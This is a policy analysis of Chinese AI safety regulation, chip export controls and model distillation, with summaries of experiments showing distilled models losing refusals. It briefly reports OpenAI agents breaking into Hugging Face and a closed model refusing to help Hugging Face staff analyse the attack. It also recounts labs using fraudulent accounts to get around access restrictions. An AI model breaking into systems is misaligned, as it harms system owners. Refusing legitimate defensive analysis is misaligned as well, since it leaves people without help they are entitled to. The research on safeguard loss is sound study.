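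The review makes developers spend real money and time on controlling their models' behaviour, but mostly to meet political requirements. ChinaTalk found that the CAC's rules and enforcement seldom emphasise biological or chemical weapons, or models that pursue goals their makers didn't intend. When leading Chinese models did badly on tests of such risks, regulators hardly reacted. The human rights group HRIC argues in its *Digital Rights Report* (2026) that political requirements increasingly shape the design of Chinese AI systems.

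The review also leaves a gap where substitution matters most. The filing duty applies to services offered to the public, so a model that a state bank runs only for its own staff can fall outside it. A bank under orders to buy Chinese software may therefore receive a model that no regulator has examined, even for content.

### What CAICT's tests add

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, tests some of what the content review misses. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a voluntary scheme that began in April 2024. Companies register their models, and CAICT tests them, issues certificates and publishes results. The 2026 round includes coding models, AI smartphones, agents and platforms for building models.

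In July 2025 CAICT published ratings of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, based on tests that focused on coding. It put one model in its safest category, "controllable risk", and rated three low risk, nine medium and two high. When testers tried to make a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 misbehave, its rate of harmful output tripled. CAICT and Ant Group, a financial technology company, jointly examined DeepSeek's R1 and found sensitive material in 6% of the reasoning it writes out before its answers. They called this a new type of content risk.

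CAICT, a state institute, has been willing to report that most of the Chinese models it rated carried medium or high risk. Its tests come closer to the cyber risks of frontier models than the content review does. But companies can decline to take part, and CAICT publishes most results without naming the model. ChinAI also points to an interview with Zhang Linghan, a legal scholar who directs a Chinese institute of AI governance. The interview describes Chinese rules for frontier AI as depending mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and timely reports to the government. The rules don't require regular red-teaming, in which experts attack a model to expose its weaknesses.

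### Can a buyer reject a domestic model as unsafe?

The measures differ in what they check, and also in whether a supplier can do anything to pass.

| Measure | What officials or managers check | What a supplier can do |
|---|---|---|
| Document 79, as reported | Origin | Be Chinese |
| Industry ministry's warning on Claude Code | Data flows | Remove the hidden code |
| Alibaba's staff ban | Data flows, by its own account | Nothing, as Alibaba barred Anthropic's tools outright |
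| DHS order on DeepSeek | Origin, on grounds of data flows and possible malware | Nothing, though agencies could seek exceptions |
| Suspension of Mythos and Fable | A frontier risk (cyber misuse), with access depending on nationality | Strengthen the safeguards |
| CAC filing | Content | Pass the review |
| CAICT assessments | Security weaknesses and harmful output under attack | Volunteer, then score well |

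As Lin describes it, Document 79 doesn't require state firms to choose any particular Chinese product, so they can turn down one domestic model and buy another. Lin also found that some state companies were delaying the replacement of software essential to their core business because they doubted the stability and performance of the domestic alternatives.

A closer case came in March 2026, when state agencies and the largest banks received notices warning them, for security reasons, against installing OpenClaw, an AI agent that can operate a user's computer, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies*. Some had to report existing installations for checks and possible removal. Some staff could not install it even on personal phones that used the company network, while other notices required only prior approval (Taipei Times, 2026). These institutions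 can evidently refuse an AI product because it is risky. But OpenClaw began as a foreign open-source project, and higher authorities gave the order to avoid it. Neither example shows a state buyer rejecting a Chinese model because its safeguards were weak.

A buyer who wanted to do that would struggle to find evidence of a model's safety. A CAC filing shows only that the developer met the content rules. CAICT's ratings would be more useful, but a bank choosing among Qwen, GLM and DeepSeek cannot tell which two of the 15 rated models were high risk. Managers also have little incentive to wait for a safer model, because quarterly updates record how much foreign software a company has replaced, and waiting would make them appear to be behind. Gan's model describes this problem, with an authority that can check dates but not risks.

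Feedback from users won't necessarily fill the gap. Han Lin, a business adviser, told the journalist Liza Lin that domestic software companies gain from guaranteed demand because "the growth of software requires continuous feedback from users". That has worked for KylinOS, a Chinese operating system. A local official recalled that it took a whole day to open and close a spreadsheet in 2016, but by 2024 he found it about as usable as Windows 7. Office workers notice a slow spreadsheet immediately, but they are unlikely to discover that a model would help someone design a pathogen, so their complaints do little to fix that kind of flaw.

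#### A captive market or a powerful customer

The rules may create a captive market in which Chinese developers no longer have to match a foreign lab that competes on safety. Anthropic is the obvious candidate for such a lab, since its founders left OpenAI to build a more safety-focused company. But Anthropic had already closed its services to China before the 2026 warnings, so those warnings mainly shut down a grey market.

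Strong safeguards also don't always win customers. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Hugging Face's staff first asked a closed American model to help them analyse the attack. The model's safeguards flagged the request as hacking and blocked it. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*, Hugging Face then did the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu (now Z.ai).

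On the opposite reading, the Chinese state is a customer powerful enough to demand safety. Its state sector spent more than 48 trillion yuan (about $6.6 trillion) in 2022. Chinese developers already produce thousands of test results for the content review because their launches depend on it. Regulators could add questions about weapons or cyber attacks to the existing question bank, although testing dangerous capabilities properly also requires specialists. ChinaTalk argues that AI agents may force the state to demand safety, because keyword lists are a poor way to control systems that make payments or send messages. If regulators held developers liable for what their agents do, they would need people who can attack the agents and find faults before they cause harm.

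Governments have real power over suppliers, but they can also use it against safeguards. In February 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, demanded that Anthropic allow "any lawful use" of its models. Anthropic refused to permit mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's models. According to an account from Fudan University in Shanghai, the Pentagon had also considered using a Cold War law to requisition the model and modify it.

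Anthropic was able to refuse because it had many other customers, and Prospect notes that it gained market share that year. Refusing would have been much harder for a developer that lived on state contracts. When a lab relies on the state, its safety work therefore depends on what officials want. So far, Chinese officials have used their influence mainly to get domestic products and content they find acceptable.

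Purchasing rules therefore don't reward work on frontier risks, but this doesn't mean they cause labs to cut it. They would reduce this work only if foreign competition would otherwise have pushed Chinese labs to do more, but the leading American labs were not selling in China anyway. The 2027 deadline is a more plausible source of harm. However, the evidence shows buyers hurrying, and nobody has documented a developer that dropped a safety test to meet the deadline.

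### Testing all capable models, wherever they come from

Governments could judge models by testing them rather than by where they come from. Just Security's article argues for this in response to the American debate over Kimi K3. After Moonshot released the model, US officials accused the company of training it on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable, which Moonshot denied. The officials also considered restricting Chinese models, so 179 AI companies signed a letter asking them to leave Chinese open-weight models available. OpenAI, Google and others joined later.

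The article proposes that every sufficiently capable model, American or Chinese, should pass tests for cyber attacks, biological weapons and loss of human control before anyone can offer it on the American market. Testing would continue afterwards, and regulators could withdraw a model if a new fault emerged. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has suggested having the tests run by an industry organisation under government supervision, like the one that regulates American stockbrokers. A bill in Congress would instead have CAISI oversee a network of approved auditors. Anthropic did not sign the letter and wants separate measures against distillation by Chinese companies, but it too favours testing all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

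DeepSeek gains nothing in Washington from better safeguards while a ban excludes it for being Chinese. If all suppliers faced the same safety test, better safeguards could win DeepSeek customers, and an American lab that neglected its safeguards would lose customers.

One objection is that Beijing would not submit Chinese models to an American examiner. The article replies that China already imposes its own content review on foreign companies, and suggests that a neutral international agency might eventually test models for both countries.

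Open weights are a harder problem, because users can remove a model's safeguards and keep their copies after a regulator withdraws it. A careful examiner would therefore test an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, and a very capable model might fail that test however much its developer had spent on safety. The leading Chinese labs publish their weights far more often than the leading American ones, so even a fair examiner might fail mostly Chinese models, and the Chinese government would probably see that as another ban.

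China could apply the same principle to its own purchasing without waiting for an agreement. CAICT already rates domestic models by risk, and SASAC already collects progress reports from state firms. If SASAC required those firms to obtain a supplier's rating for the named model before signing a contract, the firms would have the evidence and the authority to reject a domestic model.

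## Do chip restrictions leave labs with less to spend on safety?

A shortage of chips can leave a lab with less computing power for safety work, and people in China's AI industry say that it does. How much less depends on how the lab divides the computing power it has, and published accounts contain little information about that. The US government contributes to the shortage through export controls, and China's government contributes by keeping out some chips that the US allows and encouraging labs to use Huawei's instead. Only the Chinese policy is domestic substitution, although the US controls are much of the reason for it.

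### Which safety work needs computing power?

Some safety work uses the same chips as everything else a lab does.

- In dangerous-capability tests, a model attempts tasks such as breaking into a simulated network, often many times over, so that testers can see how far it gets.
- In automated red-teaming, one model writes attacks on another model's safeguards by the thousand, and engineers use the successful ones to strengthen the safeguards.
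- Safety training occupies the training chips while it runs.
- Filters on live traffic check customers' requests and the model's answers, so their cost grows with the number of customers.

Other safety work depends mainly on people's expertise, which extra chips don't supply. Biologists and security specialists have to decide what to test for and write the tasks, and managers must decide whether a bad result should delay a release. Paul Triolo, who visited the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 for the Asia Society, says evaluators also need to know how safety training changes a model's other abilities, and how test questions can leak into training data and inflate the scores.

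Tests may also need less computing power than one would guess. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) let developers try its GLM-5.3-Flash model anonymously before releasing it in August 2026. The company's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports that developers ran more than 62 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) through it in six days. That is about 120 million tokens a second.

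China's content review uses at most 70,000 test questions. If each takes 1,000 tokens, the total is 70 million tokens, or less than a second of that traffic. Suppose the lab also runs 1,000 simulated cyber attacks, ten times each, at five million tokens an attempt. That makes 50 billion tokens, or about seven minutes of traffic. Flash is priced at a tenth of the earlier GLM-5.2, so running the same attacks on a flagship model might take the equivalent of an hour or so of that traffic. The token counts per question and per attempt are guesses, but they would have to be far too low for testing to be large compared with a few months of customer traffic.

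Filters and safety training take more computing power than tests. A filter that needs a tenth of the computing power of the model it screens adds 10% to the computing power needed to serve every customer, for as long as the service runs. A chip shortage is therefore more likely to reduce filtering and safety training than testing.

### Scarcer chips, and the work of changing them

Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher who testified to Congress in April, describes Chinese labs, especially start-ups, as short of both chips and money. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI equipment and buildings in 2025 alone. Domestic chips made up 41% of the Chinese market in 2025, and Huawei supplied about half of those. Chinese factories struggle to make more because they can't buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits.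 The older machines they use require more steps, so more chips are faulty and each working chip costs more.

The chips are also weaker. Practitioners at the Shanghai conference put Huawei's about two generations behind the leading foreign ones, and one called them "less than H100", a chip Nvidia launched in 2022. Huawei compensates by linking thousands of chips into one system. Alvin Wang Graylin, another of the Asia Society's visitors, considers this an expensive but workable way to train models. Safety tests and filters, however, consist almost entirely of inference, the work of answering requests once a model is trained. Graylin thinks linking chips does much less to lower the cost of inference.

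Changing chips also takes engineers' time. The chips in Z.ai's domestic cluster had too little memory and moved data too slowly to handle very long documents easily, so the company had to build its own software to run GLM-5.3-Flash on them. It reports that this work tripled performance on the same hardware, and that coding requests now cost about as much to serve as they would on imported chips. That contradicts Graylin's pessimism about inference, at least for a model designed to be cheap. An AI agent built on GLM-5.3 halved the time the engineers needed to develop some of the code, so moving to new chips may become easier.

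Some of the extra work falls on safety staff. Triolo expects Moonshot and Alibaba to move inference, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to Huawei chips before they move the main training runs. Safety teams rely on these methods too, so they could be among the first to work on unfamiliar hardware. Labs also compress models by storing their weights less precisely, and Chan notes that too much compression can degrade performance. A lab that offers a full version on Nvidia chips and a compressed one on Huawei's may need to test both.

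#### DeepSeek's failed training runs

DeepSeek's planned R2 model is the clearest case of a lab losing computing time because of pressure to switch to domestic chips. insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025) summarises a Financial Times report that Chinese officials encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips after the success of R1. Huawei sent engineers to help, but the team could not complete a successful training run, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and kept Huawei's chips for inference. Tom's Hardware notes that using Huawei's chips for inference made some sense because many customers would be running R2 on Huawei hardware.

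This account comes from the Financial Times's three sources. If they are right, Beijing's encouragement delayed the model and used up chips and engineers that DeepSeek could have used for other work. A late lab has a reason to shorten its safety tests, but a delay can also give its safety team extra months to prepare while other engineers repair the training run. Outsiders cannot tell which happened at DeepSeek.

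The technical problem turned out to be temporary. DeepSeek released V4 in preview in April 2026, more than a year after R1, and said it had used Ascend chips to train the model (Fortune, 2026).

### How the lab's own rule decides what safety loses

In a hypothetical example, a lab has 100 units of computing power and gives 10 to safety. It then loses 40 units, which leaves 60 to divide. The teams doing capability work, meaning everything that makes the model more able, would still like the 90 units they had before.

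| The lab's rule | Safety after the cut | Capability work after the cut | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares stay the same | 6 | 54 | 10% |
| Capability work comes first | 0 | 60 | 0% |
| A fixed test suite costing 8 is mandatory, and the lab does no more | 8 | 52 | 13% |

The same shortage reduces the computing power for safety by four units, all ten, or only two. With a mandatory suite, safety's share of the computing budget rises even though the amount falls, so the lab could truthfully say it was devoting a larger share of its computing power to safety.

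Getting some chips back doesn't always help safety work. If the lab rents 20 units abroad, it has 80. Safety gets 8 of them if shares stay the same or if the suite is mandatory, but still gets nothing if capability work comes first. Under that last rule, the lab would have to recover more than 30 of its 40 lost units before safety received any.

In China, the content review is the mandatory part of safety work, and running its questions takes so little computing power that labs would keep doing it after almost any cut. Dangerous-capability tests and other work on frontier risks are voluntary and easier to cut. A chip shortage could therefore lead a lab to drop its tests for cyber attacks while keeping its political filters.

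Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement* hints that the company follows more than one of these rules. The company describes four things that determine how capable a model can become, and says it directs resources to whichever promises "the highest immediate return" at each stage. Safety isn't one of the four, though a list of what makes models more capable wouldn't normally include it. The company also says that it completes a safety assessment before publishing a model's weights and has outside specialists check the most dangerous abilities. If it never makes exceptions, that commitment works like the mandatory suite, except that Z.ai decides what the assessment includes and can change it.

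### The testimony from Shanghai

Several people at the July conference argued to Graylin that American limits on computing power can undermine safety, because labs short of resources have less for testing and evaluation and are more likely to cut corners. They said Washington would make more computing power available if safety were a real priority.

They have an obvious interest in saying so. Graylin most often heard requests for Washington to take Chinese firms off its sanctions and export-control lists, and other people wanted access to the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. He doesn't name the people who made the safety argument, and he gives no example of a lab dropping a test because it had too few chips. It is also surprising that they singled out testing, which probably needs less computing power than filters or safety training.

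Graylin also found at the conference that labs generally treat safety as compliance, not as a research priority of their own. They follow the government's rules, which they already find burdensome, and loss of control hardly features in their plans. These findings are easier to believe than the others because they are less flattering to the industry. If they are right, most labs resemble the one in the last row of the table. A lab that does only what regulators require would spend 8 units on safety whether it had 60 units of computing power or 100.

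The testimony still deserves some weight, because labs that are short of chips plausibly do cut corners on safety, and people who work in them are well placed to know. It would be much stronger evidence if one of them named a test or filter that their lab had dropped, or if a lab restored one after gaining new access to chips.

### What the accounts of Z.ai and MiniMax show

Z.ai and its competitor MiniMax are listed in Hong Kong, so they have to publish accounts. International accounting rules require a company to disclose its total research and development expense, but not how much of it goes to safety. A missing safety figure therefore doesn't prove that a company spends nothing on safety.

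Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, which Z.ai published under its earlier registered name, reports research and development spending of 3.18 billion yuan, up 45% from the previous year. The company attributes the rise to a larger research team, share-based pay and fees to outside suppliers of computing power. Neither the income statement nor the review of spending has a line for safety. The computing fees presumably cover both training runs and the automated attacks Z.ai runs on its own model.

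Z.ai spent 2.13 billion yuan on research and development in six months, a third more than a year earlier, according to its interim results for 2026. It also divides its computing budget among three stages of training, so it evidently keeps fairly detailed records and could probably estimate what it spends on safety if investors or regulators asked.

These totals also show that the example simplifies by having the lab lose 40% of its budget. Z.ai's budget is growing, but it buys less computing power than the company wants, and Z.ai complained of a shortage from February 2026. It had ways to respond other than cutting safety, and it passed some of the shortage on to customers. Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) mentions reports that Z.ai was restricting customers' use of its models, and the company's annual results describe an 83% rise in the price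 of connecting to them.

Z.ai's plans for the money it raised in January 2026 are no more revealing. Jiemian's *China's Zhipu AI debuts in Hong Kong* puts the net proceeds at HK$4.17 billion, with 70% for developing models and about 10% for the company's online platform. Caixin Global (2025) lists partnerships and working capital as the other uses. Safety work could fall under model development, but the company didn't promise investors any particular amount for it.

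Z.ai's first *Environmental, Social and Governance Report* (2026) describes its safety work at greater length. An ethics committee reviews models before development and again before launch. Automated systems check all generated content against a database of more than 500,000 sensitive terms, staff review selected cases, and an internal team attacks the defences to find weaknesses. The rules for people who label training data follow "the core socialist values". Most of these measures serve content review, although the filters are also meant to stop users from carrying out cyber attacks. The company discloses its water consumption and its charitable donations (13.47 million yuan), but not the cost of these safety measures.

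According to the interim results, Z.ai and several security teams, with GLM's help, found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity. Because these flaws are in other people's software, reporting them makes that software safer and advertises the model's skill, but it doesn't make GLM harder to misuse. The company also writes that, commercially, "open-source and safety are not cost items", meaning that they bring in users and customers.

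The accounts do show that neither company earns enough to cover its research and development. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) gives revenue of $116.6 million and gross profit of $20.8 million. The company spent about $297 million on research and development in the same period, some 14 times its gross profit. At Z.ai the ratio was about 8.5. Both companies depend on investors, who might press for faster releases even if chips were plentiful. This dependence should be counted among the other differences between Chinese and American labs, not as an effect of substitution pressure.

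### Getting round the limit

Chinese labs have always had access to chips beyond those the controls leave them. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) described firms stockpiling chips before new restrictions, buying smuggled ones and renting others through cloud companies. Two years later, people at the Shanghai conference said that the most advanced Chinese models still relied largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which labs accessed through partners abroad. Labs now also train models on domestic chips. Baidu used more than 5,000 of its own chips to train one family of models, and Zhipu and China Telecom each announced a model trained entirely on Chinese hardware.

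Labs have also learned to get more out of limited computing power. Tencent trained its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s, weaker chips that Nvidia could still sell to China at the time. Like many Chinese models, it uses only part of its network for each token, which saves computing power. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, saves more. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese research put relatively more emphasis on compressing models and running them efficiently. This shift may have been a response to the controls, but the timing alone doesn't prove that.

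Efficiency should help safety too, because a more efficient model takes less computing power to test. Z.ai reports that its inference cost per token fell by 80% in 2026, so a test run in the summer would need a fifth of the computing power it needed in January. But customers' use of its models rose more than fortyfold over roughly the same period, which at a fifth of the cost per token makes the total cost about eight times higher. A lab growing that fast can still be short of chips after becoming much more efficient, and its filters also have to check the additional requests.

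More chips don't guarantee more safety work. Moonshot has allegedly used Blackwell chips in South-East Asia, yet the safeguards on its Kimi K3 model failed in joint British and American tests. A chip shortage also seems unlikely to explain the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face. Both cases concern how models behaved, not what their developers spent, but they are evidence against the idea that a lack of chips is the main reason safety work falls short.

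### Weaker models and bought time

If a chip shortage slows a lab's progress, the lab also has less to test, so a smaller safety budget might still be enough.

By late 2026 Chinese labs were too close to the frontier to justify doing much less safety work. In April, Chan put the leading Chinese models "several months or more" behind the American ones. In October the research group Epoch AI put open-weight models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), calculated that on 3 December Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Chinese labs therefore face dangers that the leading labs met only a few months earlier. They can learn from the leading labs' published tests, but they can't skip many of them. The gap doesn't show how much the chip controls slowed Chinese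 labs, because nobody knows how far those labs would have got with all the chips they wanted.

Supporters say the controls are meant to gain time by making Chinese labs adapt to weaker domestic chips. They cite projections in Congress that China won't match Nvidia's H200 until 2028. Chan agrees that the controls slow Chinese labs in the near term, but he thinks they may speed up China's chipmaking in the long run.

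Even if the controls reduced safety spending in China, they could still make the world safer by giving American developers and governments extra months to prepare defences against dangerous models. That benefit might outweigh the loss of a few safety tests in China, depending partly on how long the delay lasts. Graylin judges that the controls still place a real burden on Chinese labs, but that further tightening would achieve less because the labs have now organised their work around the chip shortage.

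## Do safeguards survive when a model is trained on a foreign model's outputs?

Distillation lets a lab that is short of chips improve a model with little computing power, but it often weakens safeguards. In most published experiments, small models became more willing to help with harmful requests after training on a stronger model's answers. Further safety training can repair much of the damage, so a finished model's safeguards depend on whether its developer does this training. American companies and agencies accuse most of China's leading labs of distilling American models on a huge scale. Anthropic, which has given the most detailed account, also claims that safeguards are lost in the process but has published no measurements of this.

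### How distillation works, and what it leaves out

A lab sends a stronger model, called the teacher, a set of prompts, often tens of thousands of variations on one kind of task, such as repairing faulty code. It saves the answers, along with the teacher's written reasoning if it can get it. In supervised training, the lab then adjusts the weights of its own model, the student, so that it is more likely to produce the teacher's answers.

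The teacher can also grade the student's work. It scores several attempts at a task against a list of criteria, and reinforcement learning then makes the student more likely to give high-scoring answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek used Claude for both purposes and also had it write "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders. If Anthropic is right, DeepSeek was using an American model to help it prepare for China's content review.

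Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, copies only what appears in those outputs. Many safeguards are part of the service around the original model, such as filters that block requests before they reach it, staff who look for abuse, and the power to close accounts.

The student model could learn refusals, since they are text, but few are likely to get into the training data. A lab that wants a model that programs better sends the teacher programming tasks, which it has little reason to refuse. If the teacher does refuse one, the lab will probably discard the refusal because it is useless as an example of good code. Grading code on whether it works also rewards a working cyber weapon, unless somebody adds a criterion about harm.

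The student may also stop refusing requests it used to refuse. Distillation changes the weights that produce those refusals, and a set of helpful answers contains nothing that rewards the student for continuing to refuse. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a narrow task erases earlier learning.

A student model might pick up a teacher's caution even if the training data contains no refusals. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) describes "subliminal learning", in which a student picks up a teacher's traits from data unrelated to them. In principle, a student could become more cautious by training on a cautious teacher's code. But the researchers who discovered the effect saw it mainly when teacher and student started from the same base model, which Claude and Qwen did not.

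### The accusations

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) gives larger numbers and adds more labs.

| Lab | Exchanges with Claude, February account | Exchanges with Claude, September account |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
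| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Named, without a count |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

These figures include grading and data cleaning as well as answers collected for training, so they don't show how much of Claude's output went into any Chinese model. Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses, request data and, in some cases, information from other companies, but outsiders can't check those records.

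Some of the exchanges came from the labs' own customers. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's. One customer was an engineer at a major Chinese state-owned company who was building an internal system there. If this account is correct, the engineer was using an American model while believing it was Chinese, and anyone who tested Kimi through Moonshot's online service at the time may have tested Claude's safeguards instead. Testers can avoid this by downloading Kimi's weights and running the model themselves.

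Other American companies have made similar complaints. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and harvested its models' outputs, according to Just Security. Google reported an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, sent federal agencies a memo accusing actors based mostly in China of "industrial-scale" campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

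On 8 September, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI gave more detail in a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese AI companies. They named six firms: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. They called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and said that it happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that the agencies did not claim the Chinese government directed it.

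Part of the advisory is hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the dates they give still don't fit. This is a reason not to rely on the advisory's details, but it doesn't refute the broader accusation, which several American companies have made separately.

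### The denials, and what each side stands to gain

China's foreign ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited the country's progress to technological self-reliance, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The commerce ministry also called the allegations groundless, but it defended distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). It threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. None of the six firms responded to requests for comment on the advisory, although Moonshot had earlier denied training Kimi K3 on Fable.

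The ministry is right that distillation is common, and Anthropic itself calls it legitimate when a developer has permission. The dispute is over fake accounts and violations of terms of service, which the ministry doesn't address when it defends the technique.

Anthropic has both a commercial and a political interest in the matter. The labs it accuses sell cheaper competing models. It also supports export controls on chips, and in its February post it argues that distillation is another reason for them, because large-scale distillation needs advanced chips. In June it wrote to American lawmakers that Alibaba's campaign helped turn hundreds of billions of dollars of American investment into "a massive subsidy for our geopolitical competitors" (quoted in Lawfare). Critics could also point to Anthropic's own conduct. In 2025 it paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it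 of downloading pirated books to train its models (Fortune, 2026).

The government agencies published their advisory a few weeks before planned talks between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. The same day, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". China's defenders have interests too. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, who called the charge against Alibaba a "kick away the ladder" tactic. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused in September of buying Claude conversations from data vendors and training on them.

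The claim that distilled models lose safeguards needs its own evidence, even if every accusation about access is true. In February, Anthropic wrote that illicitly distilled models were "unlikely to retain" safeguards. By September, it said that Claude's safeguards "do not transfer", but neither statement gives a refusal rate for a distilled model. Testers can measure how often Kimi or Qwen refuses today. To learn how distillation affected that rate, they would also need a version of the same model trained without distillation, which only the labs could supply.

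### What happens to refusals in experiments

Researchers have run such before-and-after comparisons on much smaller models. The experiment closest to the alleged campaigns is in Jahan and Sun (2025), *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*. In an attack that cost about $12, they sent 48,000 harmless medical questions to Meditron-7B, a medical model, and trained a general model, LLaMA-3 8B, on 25,000 of the answers. Like an outside lab, they saw only Meditron's text, and their training data contained no refusals.

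They then tried 50 harmful medical requests on all three models. The teacher failed to refuse 14% of them, the untrained base model 78% and the student 94%. An automated judge classed 66% of the teacher's outputs as unsafe, 46% of the base model's and 86% of the student's. In a larger test with 5,000 machine-written requests, the student's unsafe rate was 65%, and the teacher's and base model's were both just under 50%.

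The student was clearly the worst of the three, but in the first set of figures, the teacher refused 43 of the 50 requests and the judge still found 33 of its answers unsafe. At least 26 answers must have counted as both refusals and unsafe, so one of the measures is probably unreliable. The base model also refused so rarely that training could not have lowered its refusal rate much. And by one of two similarity measures, the student's answers to harmless questions resembled the teacher's less than the base model's did, which leaves some doubt about how much the student learned from the teacher.

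Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, distilled larger models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families into small student models that already had safety training. The students had two or three billion parameters. They were trained on a standard set of about 15,000 harmless instructions, either in a chat format, with the special markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply, or in a format without those markers.

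With the chat-format markers, the small Gemma model's rate of complying with harmful requests on one benchmark, SORRY-Bench, rose from 16% to 51%. Without them, it rose only to 19%. Qwen's rate on another benchmark, HarmBench, rose from 18% to 31% with the markers and stayed at 18% without them. Llama's rate rose either way, from 12% to 40% with the markers and to 30% without them.

The chat format also produced more useful student models. A developer that compared the formats only on usefulness would therefore pick the less safe one without noticing. In this case, the only missing safety investment would be an extra test.

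Training can weaken a model's safeguards even without a teacher model. When Budathoki and colleagues trained the small Gemma model on the dataset's own answers, its rate of compliance with unsafe requests on SORRY-Bench rose to 53%, slightly more than with distillation. On HarmBench, however, Llama did worse after distillation than after ordinary training, at 40% compared with 23%. So some of the harm blamed on foreign outputs would probably also occur if a lab trained on harmless material from any other source, including its own staff.

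#### Training on refusals can backfire

One possible remedy is to include the teacher's refusals in the training data. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*. Their teacher was o1-mini, an OpenAI model that gave unsafe answers to only 3.1% of the test prompts. They trained three open-weight student models on its responses to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages.

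The students became less safe. Over repeated runs, the share of harmful prompts that got an unsafe answer rose from 5.0% to an average of 19.7% for Gemma-2-2B and from 5.7% to 8.6% for Qwen3-8B. Llama-3-8B went from 12.5% to 13.9%, a change that could be due to chance. Larger students also became less safe, by 8.4 percentage points for a 13-billion-parameter Llama model and 6.8 for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model.

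About a third of the teacher's responses discussed a sensitive topic carefully without giving harmful help. The researchers suspected that these responses made the students less safe, because a small student may learn from them to engage with the topic. When the researchers kept only the plain refusals, Llama's unsafe rate fell to 5.9% and Qwen's to 4.0%, both lower than before distillation. Gemma's was still 12%. The plain refusals made up 57% of the original data, so training on less data may explain part of the improvement.

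Distillation can make a model less safe in some ways and safer in others. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares ordinary models with models trained on the outputs of a model that reasons step by step. The distilled models produced more toxic text in response to harmless prompts (20.3% compared with 17.7%) and more stereotypes (10.5% compared with 4.9%). But in one attack designed to extract private information, they leaked it 50% of the time, compared with 97% for the ordinary models. A lab that tested only for privacy would conclude that distillation had made its model safer.

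### How far the results apply to commercial labs

Kimi K3 and the flagship Qwen models are far larger than any student model in these experiments, and refusals may survive better in larger models. The experiments also relied mainly on LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. In the study by Zhang's team, the add-on amounted to about 0.5% of the parameters. Heavier training might do more or less damage, although fully retraining Gemma gave almost the same unsafe rate as the add-on (19.8% compared with 21.6% in a single run).

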